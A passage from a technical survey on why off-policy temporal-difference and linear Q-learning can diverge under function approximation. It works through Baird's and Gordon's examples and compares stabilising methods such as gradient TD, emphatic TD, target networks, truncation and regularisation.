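Some changes to the problem remove the cause of the divergence. In *Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (2025), the weights of ordinary linear Q-learning remain bounded over 1,500 steps on a seven-state problem also named after Baird. But both actions in that problem lead to state 7, so after its first move the agent is always in the state whose updates restrain the estimates, whatever its behaviour policy. A report that an algorithm "converges on Baird's counterexample" is therefore hard to interpret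 unless it gives the transitions, the discount factor and the behaviour policy.

### Fitting the targets exactly does not always help

Baird's updates take small steps towards their targets. On the textbook problem, fitting the targets fully in each round restores stability. The features can match any seven targets exactly, so a full least-squares fit sets every value to 0.99 times the lower state's previous value. All the estimates then shrink by 1% per round, as they would in a table.

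It fails when the features cannot match the targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, with values *w* and 2*w*, already diverged under a full fit when state 2 led only to itself. Sutton and Barto present a version in which episodes can end. State 1 leads to state 2, and from state 2 the episode ends with probability η and otherwise stays there. Each round chooses the new weight *w′* that minimises

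$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + \left(2w' - (1-\eta)\,2\gamma w\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w' = \frac{6 - 4\eta}{5}\,\gamma\, w$$

With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, *w* grows by about 11% per round, even though each round finds the best possible fit to its targets. If the episode ends with probability 1/4 or more, *w* does not grow for any discount factor below 1.

As before, the growth depends on weighting the two states equally. An agent that followed these transitions with η = 0.1 would visit state 2 an average of ten times for each visit to state 1. If the fit uses those weights, *w* shrinks by about 8% per round.

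Together, the two counterexamples show that neither more capacity nor better optimisation is a general remedy on its own. Baird's has ample capacity, but its divergence depends on taking incomplete steps towards the targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's diverges even though every step is completed, because its features can't fit the targets. Enough capacity and exact fitting together would be a general remedy, since they amount to using a table.

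### A nonlinear estimate can diverge on-policy

On-policy updates would restore convergence in all these examples, but that guarantee covers only linear approximators. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator for which TD learning diverges even though the updates follow the chain's actual trajectory. Both the parameters and the estimated values grow without bound. The function is smooth, so jumps or corners do not cause the divergence.

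A ring of three states shows how this can happen. At each step the agent stays where it is or moves on to the next state, with probability one half each, and every reward is zero. The agent spends a third of its time in each state, and training updates the states in those proportions. A single parameter θ determines all three estimates:

$$V_k(\theta) = e^{0.05\,\theta}\cos\!\left(\theta + \tfrac{2\pi k}{3}\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2$$

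As θ increases, the three values rise and fall in turn, and their swings grow by about 37% with each full cycle. If the three values are plotted as the coordinates of a point, the point spirals outwards from zero. The correct answer is at the centre of the spiral, which the point approaches as θ decreases towards minus infinity.

The bootstrapped target for a state is γ times the average of its own value and its neighbour's. Averaging makes the swings smaller, but it also puts them a sixth of a cycle ahead. To make the estimates smaller, θ would have to decrease, and to move them ahead in the cycle, it has to increase. Since one full turn changes the size of the swings so little, the pull forwards is much the stronger. Averaged over the three states, the update is

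$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,e^{0.1\,\theta}\left[\frac{\sqrt{3}}{4}\gamma - 0.05\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{4}\right)\right]$$

At γ = 0.99 the bracket equals 0.39. It is positive for every value of θ, so θ always increases and the estimates spiral outwards without limit. A linear approximator could shrink all three estimates together by scaling down its weights, but on the spiral they shrink together only if θ decreases.

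A function like this is a strange choice for estimating values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) call their example somewhat contrived and describe it as "a warning rather than a ban" on nonlinear approximators. They leave open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way.

### Neural networks on Baird's problem

In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks converged stably on Baird's problem. The linear approximator also converged when they passed its inputs through layer normalisation, which rescales a set of inputs to a standard size.

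In Yue and colleagues' theory, the gradient of a neural network's output with respect to its parameters takes the place of the feature vector. The inner product of two such gradients measures how much an update for one input changes the output for another. They trace divergence to what they call self-excitation, in which an update that raises an estimate also raises its target, by enough that the next update raises the estimate further. In the textbook problem, the discounted target rises by 11.88 units and the estimate by only 10, because of the features Baird chose. A network that learns its own representation need not generalise from the upper states to the lower one in that way, which probably explains why it converged.

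The result shows that the linear divergence on this problem depends on the features, and that replacing them can stop it. It doesn't show that networks are safe from self-excitation, and a problem with seven states is too small to settle that question either way. Yue and colleagues developed the theory to explain networks that did diverge, on larger problems with fixed data sets.

### The estimate never selects the data

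In each of the divergent examples, the value estimate has no effect on which states training updates. In the textbook version, the behaviour policy takes the dashed action with probability 6/7 whether the estimated value of the lower state is 12 or 677, so the estimate keeps rising without changing the agent's behaviour. Baird's counterexample is therefore evidence about what happens when an estimate helps set its own training targets, but it doesn't test what happens when the estimate also selects the training data.

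The difference could matter a great deal even on this problem. Suppose the agent knew where each action led and chose ε-greedily with ε = 0.1. With the starting weights, the solid action leads to a state with an estimated value of 12 and the dashed action to one with an estimated value of 3, so the agent would take the solid action 95% of the time. The lower state would then receive 95% of the updates, more than the 86% needed, and the estimates would shrink for as long as that preference lasted. In 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged under an ε-greedy behaviour policy, but they also knew of no theoretical analysis. As the estimates change, however, the agent's preferred action can change, and with it the distribution of updates. Baird and Andrew Moore took up this harder case in 1998. Their *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* opens by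 discussing convergence under greedy exploration, and notes that Q-learning and its on-policy relative Sarsa can both fail to converge on simple problems.

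## Which changes to the algorithm guarantee stability?

The changes proven to guarantee stability either replace the TD matrix *A*, which off-policy data can make unstable, with a stable one, or limit the targets.

The left-and-right problem with two states makes them easy to compare once it has rewards. Let a move to the right earn −0.98 from state 1 and 0.02 from state 2, with γ = 0.99. The target policy always goes right, so the true values are 1 and 2, and *w* = 1 represents them exactly. The behaviour policy picks each direction half the time. Both *A* and *b* then equal −0.47, and the average semi-gradient update is

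$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(b - Aw) = w + 0.47\,\alpha\,(w - 1)$$

Any error grows. A learner that starts at *w* = 0 heads for minus infinity, although the right answer is only one unit away.

### Residual gradients

The most direct repair is to differentiate the target as well as the estimate. Baird (1995) proposed this residual gradient update together with his counterexample:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\big(\phi(s) - \gamma\,\phi(s')\big)$$

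The residual gradient algorithm performs gradient descent on the mean squared Bellman error, which is the average TD error in each state, squared and then averaged over states. For small enough steps, this loss falls on average whatever the data distribution, so the targets can't keep moving away from the estimates. In the two-state problem, the average update becomes −0.48α(*w* − 1), and *w* converges to 1. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the guarantee also covers nonlinear approximators and off-policy data under mild conditions, though only for convergence to a local minimum.

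One drawback, which Baird showed, is that the method can learn very slowly. For a state that leads back to itself with zero reward and has its own table entry, TD learning shrinks the entry by a fraction α(1 − γ) per update, while the residual gradient shrinks it by α(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the residual gradient is a hundred times slower. Baird therefore proposed a mixture of the two updates, which multiplies the term γφ(*s′*) by a number between 0 and 1. In the two-state problem, any number above about 0.49 is enough for convergence, but the threshold depends on the problem.

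Random transitions cause a subtler difficulty. The gradient of the squared average error is a product of two averages over the next state, one of δ and one of γφ(*s′*) − φ(*s*). An unbiased estimate of the product needs two independent samples of the next state, and an agent acting in the world gets only one. If it uses the same sample twice, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2 \mid s] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta \mid s)$$

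and so also penalises unpredictability that no estimate can remove. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. The single-sample method settles on 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, even with a separate table entry for each state, because moving B and C towards A makes the transitions look less surprising. A simulator that can replay the same state avoids this double-sampling problem, as do deterministic transitions.

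### Gradient TD methods

Gradient TD methods descend a different loss, the projected Bellman error. This measures the distance between the estimate and the best fit to its own targets that the features allow, so it ignores errors that no choice of parameters could remove. With *C* = Φᵀ*D*Φ, the linear case has the form

$$\|\Pi T V - V\|_d^2 = (b - A\theta)^\top C^{-1} (b - A\theta)$$

Its gradient also contains a product of averages. The solution is to learn one of the two averages separately, with a second set of weights *u* that predicts the TD error from the features:

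$$u \leftarrow u + \beta\,(\delta - \phi(s)^\top u)\,\phi(s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\phi(s) - \gamma\phi(s')\big)\,\phi(s)^\top u$$

(Importance ratios multiply δ in the first update and the whole step in the second when the behaviour policy chose the actions.) Since *u* summarises many past transitions, one fresh sample of the next state is enough. Once *u* has caught up, the distance from the solution evolves as

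$$\theta - \theta^* \leftarrow (I - \alpha A^\top C^{-1} A)(\theta - \theta^*)$$

The new matrix is positive definite whenever *A* is invertible, whatever the signs of *A*'s eigenvalues. In the two-state problem it equals 0.47²/2.5, or about 0.088, so *w* converges to 1 about a fifth as fast as it moves away from 1 under semi-gradient TD.

Squaring *A* also makes learning slow when *A* is close to zero, and if *A* is singular, the loss has more than one minimum. *R-GTD* (2026) adds regularisation for the singular case, proves convergence, and bounds the distance between the result and the best approximation of the true values possible with the given features.

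The main practical obstacle to gradient TD is the second set of weights, which must learn faster than the first. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) reports that practitioners rarely use gradient TD methods because these extra weights may add variance and need a step size that is hard to tune. This was still the case in 2026, when *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* credited gradient TD with stronger guarantees but listed three standard deep algorithms, DQN, SAC and PPO, as semi-gradient methods.

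Recent work has extended the idea beyond linear features, usually by replacing φ with the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the parameters. *Convergent NMPC-based Reinforcement Learning Using Deep Expected Sarsa and Nonlinear Temporal Difference* (2025) does this for a controller that computes its values by solving an optimal control problem. With a nonlinear approximator, however, these "features" change with the parameters, and the exact gradient includes second-derivative terms. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) examines TDC, a close relative of the update above, and reports no known earlier work that derived closed-form gradients for TDC with neural networks or analysed its convergence there. The theory for deep networks is therefore recent, and it has not yet produced a widely used algorithm.

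The guarantee is also weaker when the agent improves its policy as well as evaluating it. Greedy-GQ, the corresponding version of Q-learning, minimizes a non-convex loss. Chen and colleagues point out that it converges only to a stationary point, with no bound on how far that point is from the optimal values.

### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps the semi-gradient and changes how much each update counts. It maintains a running number called the follow-on trace, which multiplies the usual update:

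$$F_t = 1 + \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,F_t\,\rho_t\,\delta_t\,\phi(s_t)$$

The trace gives a state more weight when the target policy would often reach it from the states in the data. The values of these states serve as targets for updating other states, but off-policy data tends to provide too few updates to correct those values.

The on-policy proof needs only a small change. Let *f*(*s*) be the average total weight that state *s* receives. From the definition of the trace,

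$$f(s') = d(s') + \gamma \sum_s f(s)\,P(s,s')$$

so one step of the target policy cannot raise the weight on any state by more than a factor of 1/γ. Averaging over next states can then increase the norm by at most 1/√γ. Discounting by γ more than cancels that, which leaves *y*ᵀ*Ay* ≥ (1 − √γ)‖*v*‖², with the norm now weighted by *f*. The bound holds for any linear features, as long as the data cover the states and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy takes.

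At γ = 0.9, *f* in the left-and-right problem is 0.5 for state 1 and 9.5 for state 2. State 2 now has 95% of the weight instead of half, and *A* changes from −0.2 to 3.4.

The drawback is that the trace has infinite variance in this problem. It resets to 1 after each move to the left, so learning continues where a full product of ratios would have stopped it for good. But each move to the right multiplies the trace by 1.8 and adds 1. After ten such moves in a row, which have a probability of about one in a thousand, it reaches 802, compared with a long-run average of 10. Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, call emphatic methods perhaps the most promising line of research on off-policy TD, but they also quote Sutton and Barto, who wrote that on Baird's problem it is "nigh impossible to get consistent results" from them in experiments.

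### Target networks

With a target network, a delayed copy θ̄ of the parameters, the linear Q-learning update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_b \phi(s',b)^\top \bar\theta - \phi(s,a)^\top\theta\Big)\phi(s,a)$$

The copy θ̄ either resets to the current θ every *k* updates or moves slowly towards it. While θ̄ stays fixed, learning is ordinary regression on fixed targets, which is stable for any data distribution that covers the features. Overall stability depends on whether the rounds of fitting shrink the error.

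On Baird's problem they do, because the features can match any targets. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, tested the textbook version of the problem with constant learning rates. Policy evaluation and Q-learning both converged when the targets came from a slowly updated copy of the weights, including when the behaviour policy depended on the estimates. The standard algorithms diverged, even with mild regularisation.

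A periodic copy stabilises learning only if it changes rarely enough. Fellows and colleagues tested several intervals on Baird's problem with a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The estimates diverged when the copy changed every 1, 5 or 10 updates, more slowly at the longer intervals, and converged at 500 and above. For the textbook version with averaged updates, a direct calculation gives a threshold for convergence of just under 80 updates per copy. Their theory explains this by treating the learning as a blend of TD learning and complete fitting, with the share of TD shrinking as *k* grows. It also implies that a periodic copy gives no lasting protection if the step size decays to zero, because every round then amounts to a few tiny TD steps. With a fixed step size, the parameters converge only to a neighbourhood of the solution, and smaller steps make that neighbourhood smaller.

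If fitting completely in each round diverges, waiting longer between target updates does not help. In the two-state problem each round gives *w′* = 1.188*w* − 0.188, which moves away from 1. Fellows and colleagues add a regularisation term that vanishes when the two copies agree, so it does not change the solution. The two-state problem is an exception to their conclusion that tuning can then secure convergence on any problem. With the extra term, the inner loop's fixed point *w* satisfies *H*(*w* − 1) = *N*(*w̄* − 1), and *N* − *H* remains 0.47 because the term does not change the ordinary TD update. The inner loop settles only if *H* is positive, as their theorem requires, but then *N*/*H* exceeds 1 and each round increases the error.

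Zhang and colleagues' proof relies on stronger changes. It adds ridge regularisation, a pull of every parameter towards zero with strength η, and two projections that keep the parameters inside large balls. It also requires sufficiently small features. Under these conditions linear Q-learning converges to a solution of

$$(A + \eta I)\,\theta = b$$

where *A* and *b* themselves depend on the policies that θ induces. The behaviour policy may change with the estimates at every step, if it does so smoothly and keeps exploring, and it need not resemble the greedy policy. Earlier proofs usually fixed the behaviour policy and required it to be close to the target policy. Zhang and colleagues leave open when a target network would suffice without ridge regularisation.

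Chen and colleagues object that the regularised algorithm solves a different problem. When it stores values in a table and explores all *N* state–action pairs uniformly, it replaces the discount factor γ with γ/(1 + η*N*). For the 14 pairs in Baird's problem and η = 0.01, this reduces a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.87. Rewards then lose most of their influence beyond about eight steps, rather than a hundred. The best policy under the new discount factor may differ from the best policy under the original one.

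### Truncating the targets

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Chen and colleagues use this fact to stabilise linear Q-learning without changing the discount γ. Their algorithm uses a target network and clips every next-state estimate to the range ±1/(1 − γ) before using it in a target. The guarantee requires a behaviour policy that tries every action in every state and keeps visiting all states.

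Without clipping, the error that a fit introduces can grow with the estimates, so discounting may never catch up. With clipping, no round can add more than a fixed amount $\mathcal{E}$, the worst gap between a set of targets and its clipped best fit. The error therefore obeys

$$e_{t+1} \le \gamma\,e_t + \mathcal{E} + (\text{error of the inner loop})$$

and discounting reduces the effect of earlier rounds. In the limit this leaves at most $\mathcal{E}/(1-\gamma)$, plus inner-loop errors that smaller steps and longer rounds reduce. With a table, $\mathcal{E}$ is zero and the algorithm finds the optimal values.

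The bound can be too loose to be informative. Chen and colleagues test a problem with two states and two actions, in which the four estimated action values are *w*, 2*w*, 2*w* and 4*w*. A target network alone diverges there for γ > 5/6. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards scaled so that the largest is 1, exact fitting with truncation settles on clipped estimates of about 3.1, 6.1, 6.1 and 10, while the optimal values are 8.8, 9.5, 9.05 and 10. The greedy policy is still correct, as they also found in simulation. But $\mathcal{E}$ is at least 3.6, so the bound on the error is at least 36, even though guessing zero for every value would never be wrong by more than 10.

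The result guarantees bounded error, not convergence to a single point. The truncated equation has at least one solution, but Chen and colleagues do not know whether it is unique or whether the algorithm always reaches it. They also leave open the extension to neural networks, because the inner loop's loss is then no longer convex.

### When regularisation makes things worse

Ridge regularisation looks like a cheap fix, since adding η to the diagonal of *A* raises every eigenvalue. For evaluating a fixed policy, enough of it always produces convergence, even without a target network. The two-state problem shows what can go wrong:

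$$w = \frac{b}{A + \eta} = \frac{-0.47}{\eta - 0.47}$$

A solver that computes this directly gets the right answer, *w* = 1, without regularisation (η = 0). It gets *w* = 6.7 at η = 0.4, and there is no solution at η = 0.47. Above 0.47 the updates are stable but *w* is negative, so every amount of regularisation that stabilises learning gives a worse answer than *w* = 0.

Manek and Kolter found the same effects in a chain of three states whose features could represent the true values almost perfectly. For one data distribution, the solution was no better than guessing zero everywhere, whatever the amount of regularisation, including none. For another, the error of the solution grew without limit as η approached 0.063. *A* has a negative eigenvalue for this second distribution, so step-by-step TD learning would diverge even without regularisation, and regularisation spoils only the answer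 from a direct solver. They also constructed cases in which the best η for one data distribution was useless or nearly useless for others, which matters when the data change during training.

The emphatic example is stronger evidence that regularisation can cause a failure by itself. COF-PAC, an algorithm from 2020, learns the emphasis weights with a form of TD instead of computing the noisy trace. Without regularisation, it recovered the on-policy weighting and the correct values. Regularising the emphasis model shifted the weighting slightly, and at a strength of about 0.0002 the error in the values became arbitrarily large. Regularising the value model separately did not fix this error.

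Manek and Kolter also trained 100 small neural networks, each with three hidden units, on a nine-state chain. With some data distributions, the networks did worse than always guessing zero, with or without regularisation. Around a regularisation coefficient of η = 0.001, the error rose before it fell. This is a toy experiment, and they still consider regularisation reasonable for those who test coefficients over several orders of magnitude.

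### Where the stable methods settle

For the two-state problem with true values of 1 and 2, exact average updates starting from *w* = 0 lead to the following results:

| Method | Estimates reached |
|---|---|
| Semi-gradient TD | diverge |
| Residual gradient, gradient TD or emphatic TD | 1 and 2 |
| Target network alone, with complete fits | diverge |
| Target network with ridge regularisation, η = 1 | −0.89 and −1.77 |
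| Target network with targets clipped at ±100 | −60 and −100 (clipped) |

The last row shows truncation applied to policy evaluation, which Chen and colleagues' theorem for Q-learning does not cover. Truncation stops the divergence only when the estimate reaches the edge of the permitted range.

The three successful methods agree because the features can represent the true values. Suppose instead that the true values are 1 and 2.1, which no *w* matches exactly, and that the behaviour policy goes right 96% of the time. Gradient TD then settles on 3.55 and 7.10, the residual gradient on 1.10 and 2.20, and emphatic TD on 1.05 and 2.10. Gradient TD does badly because it finds the same solution that semi-gradient TD would reach if it converged, and *A* is almost zero under this distribution. Kolter showed in 2011 that the error of that solution can be arbitrarily large when the data are far from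 on-policy and the features are even slightly inadequate. When Zhang and colleagues tested his two-state example, the error spiked when one state received about 71% of the updates. The spike remained at η = 0.01 but disappeared at 0.02 and 0.03, so regularisation sometimes improves the solution. Zhang and colleagues also give a general bound on the regularised error, but Manek and Kolter calculated that in the three-state chain this bound is about 2,000 times the error of guessing zero.

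## What happens when the value estimate picks the actions?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a fixed behaviour policy supplies the data. An ε-greedy or softmax agent breaks this assumption, because each update can change which actions it takes and therefore which states it visits. The estimates now influence both *P* and *D* in the matrix *A* = Φᵀ*D*(*I* − γ*P*)Φ. They affect *P* through the greedy target policy and *D* through the agent's behaviour. Whether this makes learning more stable depends on how much the agent explores.

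### How much exploration the estimates can tolerate

A problem with one state and two actions, *x* and *y*, shows why. Both actions lead back to the same state with zero reward, so all true values are zero. A single weight *w* gives *x* the estimate *w* and *y* the estimate 2*w*. If *w* is positive, *y* is the greedy action, and Q-learning uses 2γ*w* as the target for both actions. At γ = 0.99, an update of *x* adds 0.98α*w* to the weight and an update of *y* removes 0.04α*w*, the same amounts as in the two-state example.

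An agent that acts at random updates both actions equally often, and *w* diverges. A purely greedy agent updates only *y*, and *w* shrinks to zero. An ε-greedy agent takes *x* with probability ε/2, so the average change is

$$\alpha\left[0.98\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2} - 0.04\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\right] w$$

This is negative only if ε is below about 0.078. The weight shrinks with ε = 0.05, but with ε = 0.1, the final value in DQN's schedule, the weight grows slowly and without bound, even though the agent takes the greedy action 95% of the time. Q-learning can therefore diverge under an ε-greedy policy. Sutton and Barto knew of no such case in 2018.

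The on-policy proof shows how little exploration is enough to rule this out. It relied on the fact that averaging over next states cannot increase the norm of the values. In Q-learning the next value is always the greedy action's, and the agent takes that action with probability at least 1 − ε. The squared greedy values, averaged over the states that the agent visits, are therefore at most ‖*Q*‖²/(1 − ε), where the norm weights each state–action pair by its share of the data. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

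$$\theta^\top A\,\theta \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}\right)\|Q\|_d^2$$

So *A* is positive definite whenever ε < 1 − γ², for any linear features without redundancy. The limit on ε is 0.19 at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

### A boundedness theorem for linear Q-learning

That calculation covers one greedy policy at a time, and a learning agent keeps switching between them. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that the weights of ordinary linear Q-learning stay bounded when the behaviour policy changes smoothly with the estimates, a question that had been open for three decades. In the version that *Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* uses, the agent chooses among |𝒜| actions by

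$$\mu(a \mid s) = \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau_\theta\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q(s,b)/\tau_\theta\big)}, \qquad \tau_\theta = \tau_0 \max(1, \|\theta\|)$$

The policy is a softmax with some uniform exploration and an adaptive temperature. Because the temperature rises in proportion to the size of the weights θ, doubling a large weight vector leaves every action probability unchanged. With a constant temperature, the policy would switch between actions more abruptly as the estimates grew. The proofs require the average update to change gradually with θ. This also rules out an ε-greedy policy, because its action probabilities jump whenever two estimates cross.

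The theorem requires a small enough ε, a small enough τ₀ (in other words, a large enough inverse temperature), suitably decaying step sizes, and an environment in which random actions keep reaching every state. Then, with probability one,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \|\theta_t\| \le C$$

with the same constant *C* for every starting point. The algorithm needs no target network, clipping or regularisation. *Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* adds a rate for the mean squared norm of the weights, which is at most a constant plus a term that depends on the starting weights and fades as learning proceeds. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to rates that hold with probability one and to bounds that hold with high probability.

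The reason for boundedness is close to the calculation above. When the weights are very large, rewards hardly matter, and the average update is roughly −*A*θ. The agent mostly takes the action whose value appears in its targets, so training is nearly on-policy and *A* is positive definite. For some positive constants *k*₁ and *k*₂,

$$\theta^\top (b - A\theta) \;\le\; -k_1\|\theta\|^2 + k_2\|\theta\|$$

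The right-hand side is negative once ‖θ‖ exceeds *k*₂/*k*₁, so from there the average update has a component pointing back towards zero.

This is consistent with Baird's counterexample, where the behaviour policy ignores the estimates. The theorem covers agents that would respond to a high estimate by going to the lower state, where updates limit the estimates. This is a simple case of corrective feedback, in which acting on a wrong estimate produces the data that corrects it.

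The limit on ε is strict, however. *Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* proves its result for

$$\varepsilon < \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2 + \gamma^2}$$

which is about 0.012 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. The paper's own experiment, on the easier variant of Baird's problem, uses γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, about a thousand times the limit, so it does not test the theorem. The one-state problem shows that some limit is necessary, whatever the paper's title suggests.

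### Bounded estimates can still be far too high

Suppose that both actions in the one-state problem earn a reward of 1. Every policy is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With ε = 0.05 the average update is

$$\alpha\,(1.975 - 0.0145\,w)$$

and *w* converges to about 136. The estimates settle at 136 for *x* and 272 for *y*, although no policy can earn more than 100. Such soft divergence, in which the estimates exceed anything the rewards allow but stop growing, is compatible with the theorem. As ε falls to zero, *w* approaches 50, which makes the estimate for the greedy action correct and the other one half of what it should be.

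*Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* proves that the weights stay bounded in $L^2$, but the bound is loose. For 14 state–action pairs, feature vectors of length 1, zero rewards and γ = 0.99, its explicit constant exceeds ten billion, so it doesn't give practitioners a useful estimate of how large the weights will get.

Boundedness does imply that a solution exists, meaning weights at which the average update is zero when the data come from the policy those weights produce. Since the average update points inwards on the edge of a large region, a small step maps the region into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one point that the step doesn't move. If the behaviour policy is fixed, there may be no solution. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example with a single weight, and the one-state problem is another.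 If the agent acts at random and every reward is 1, the average update is positive for every *w*, so there is no solution and *w* grows for ever. If every reward is −1, there are two solutions, −1.48 and 3.19. Weights below 3.19 move to −1.48, and weights above 3.19 diverge.

Even under the adaptive policy, there can be more than one solution. Mehta and Meyn construct a problem with two weights that has two solutions, although the features can represent the optimal values exactly. They ran Q-learning ten times from the same starting weights with ε = 0.001. Nine runs approached one solution and the tenth approached the other. Liu and colleagues remark that boundedness is usually the most one can hope for without strong assumptions about the problem.

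### Greedy regions

Dividing the space of weight vectors by the greedy policy each one produces helps show what the weights do inside the bound. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, call each part a greedy region. The number of regions is finite because there are only finitely many ways to assign an action to each state. Each region is a cone because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change which action looks best.

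Within one region, an ε-greedy agent follows a fixed policy, so its data have a fixed distribution and its average update has the linear form *b* − *A*θ. This update pulls the weights towards the point *A*⁻¹*b*, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside its own region, weights close to it converge to it. If it lies in another region, the weights eventually cross a boundary, where the greedy policy changes and the update starts pulling them towards a different landmark.

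Each greedy policy applies in one region of the weight space, where updates pull the weights toward that region's landmark. Two neighbouring regions can each have a landmark on the other's side of the boundary. The weights then cross back and forth, and the greedy policy switches endlessly while the weights stay bounded. This is called chattering. Smaller steps make each crossing smaller but don't stop the switching. A simple analogue is a number that falls by a small step when it is positive and rises by the same step otherwise. As the steps shrink, the number settles at zero, even though the rule still calls for a nonzero change there.

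Gopalan and Thoppe handle this by allowing, at a boundary, any weighted average of the updates on the two sides. They prove that every long-run behaviour of the learner corresponds to a solution of the resulting equation if *A* is positive definite in every region. They assume that each training state comes directly from the current policy's long-run distribution, an idealised replay buffer. They also show that when each state and action has its own table entry, the estimates always move towards the optimal values despite the jumps at the boundaries, so the traps described below require function approximation.

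### Chattering in Gordon's example

Geoffrey Gordon published the standard example of chattering in 1996. His agent uses Sarsa, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, whose target contains the estimate for the next action actually taken instead of the maximum:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Each episode begins with a choice between an upper and a lower path. Each path passes through one middle state and then ends, with a total reward of 2 on the upper path and 1 on the lower. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The approximator gives the two middle states a single shared value *V*, so the agent has three numbers to learn: *V* and the estimates *U* and *L* for the upper and lower choices. In the form that Gopalan and Thoppe give, an episode on the upper path makes the updates

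$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(V - U), \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(2 - V)$$

and an episode on the lower path makes the updates

$$L \leftarrow L + \alpha\,(V - L), \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(1 - V)$$

Suppose α = 0.01 and the agent takes the path with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other path 10% of the time. While it prefers the upper path, *V* moves towards 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and *U* follows. *L* has the same target, so it also rises towards 1.9, but only a ninth as fast because the agent takes the lower path a ninth as often. After a few thousand episodes the two estimates are nearly equal, and a random fluctuation puts *L* ahead.

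Now the agent takes the lower path 90% of the time, and *V* starts to fall towards 1.1, by about 0.008 per episode at first. The agent now updates *L* most often, so *L* follows *V* down faster than *U* does and soon drops below *U*. The agent switches back to the upper path, *U* falls below *L*, and the cycle repeats. During this rapid switching, the agent takes each path about half the time, so *V* moves towards 1.5 and pulls both estimates down. Eventually *V* happens to rise above both estimates while *U* is higher than *L*. *U* then rises faster than *L*, the gap between them grows, and all three numbers return towards 1.9.

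The preferred estimate follows *V* faster, so a preference reinforces itself when *V* is above the estimates and undermines itself when *V* is below them. If the agent always preferred the upper path, all three numbers would converge to 1.9, and if it always preferred the lower path, they would converge to 1.1. Neither preference is sure to last, because both points lie exactly on the boundary *U* = *L*, where the preference switches.

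Training is fully on-policy in this example, so the deadly triad is absent. On-policy updates keep the estimates bounded in every greedy region, and Gordon proved in 2000 that a version of Sarsa that changes its policy only between episodes always converges to a bounded region. The chattering occurs because the approximator represents the two middle states identically and the policy changes sharply in response to small differences in estimated value.

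### Smoother policies

If abrupt switching causes chattering, a softmax policy might prevent it. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2023) reviews the supporting theory. At least one fixed point exists when the action probabilities vary continuously with the estimates, while under an ε-greedy policy there may be none. Proofs that Sarsa converges to a point also require the policy to respond only weakly to changes in the weights. The strength of a softmax policy's response is proportional to 1/τ, so these proofs require a high temperature τ.

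That smoothness requirement can keep the agent from making much use of what it learns. If the estimates for two actions differ by 1 and the temperature is 10, the agent picks the action with the higher estimate only 52% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy smooth enough for these proofs can't differ much from random choice, whereas most successful applications of Sarsa use ε-greedy or sharp softmax policies. They prove that a modified Sarsa converges to a bounded region instead of a point, however sharp the policy is. This version projects the weights back into a large ball after each update, and the region is much smaller than the ball if the rewards are not too large.

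In Gordon's example, an agent that converges to a point can do worse than one that chatters. Under a softmax policy, the average updates vanish only when *U*, *L* and *V* are all equal. Equal estimates make the agent choose each path half the time, so all three numbers must be 1.5, whatever the temperature. An agent that settles there keeps choosing equally between a path worth 2 and a path worth 1, and earns 1.5 per episode on average. The chattering agent earns an average of 1.9 per episode during its long spells on the upper path. Sutton noted in 1999, when he listed chattering among the field's open questions, that a chattering solution can be completely satisfactory in practice.

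### Several end states from one starting point

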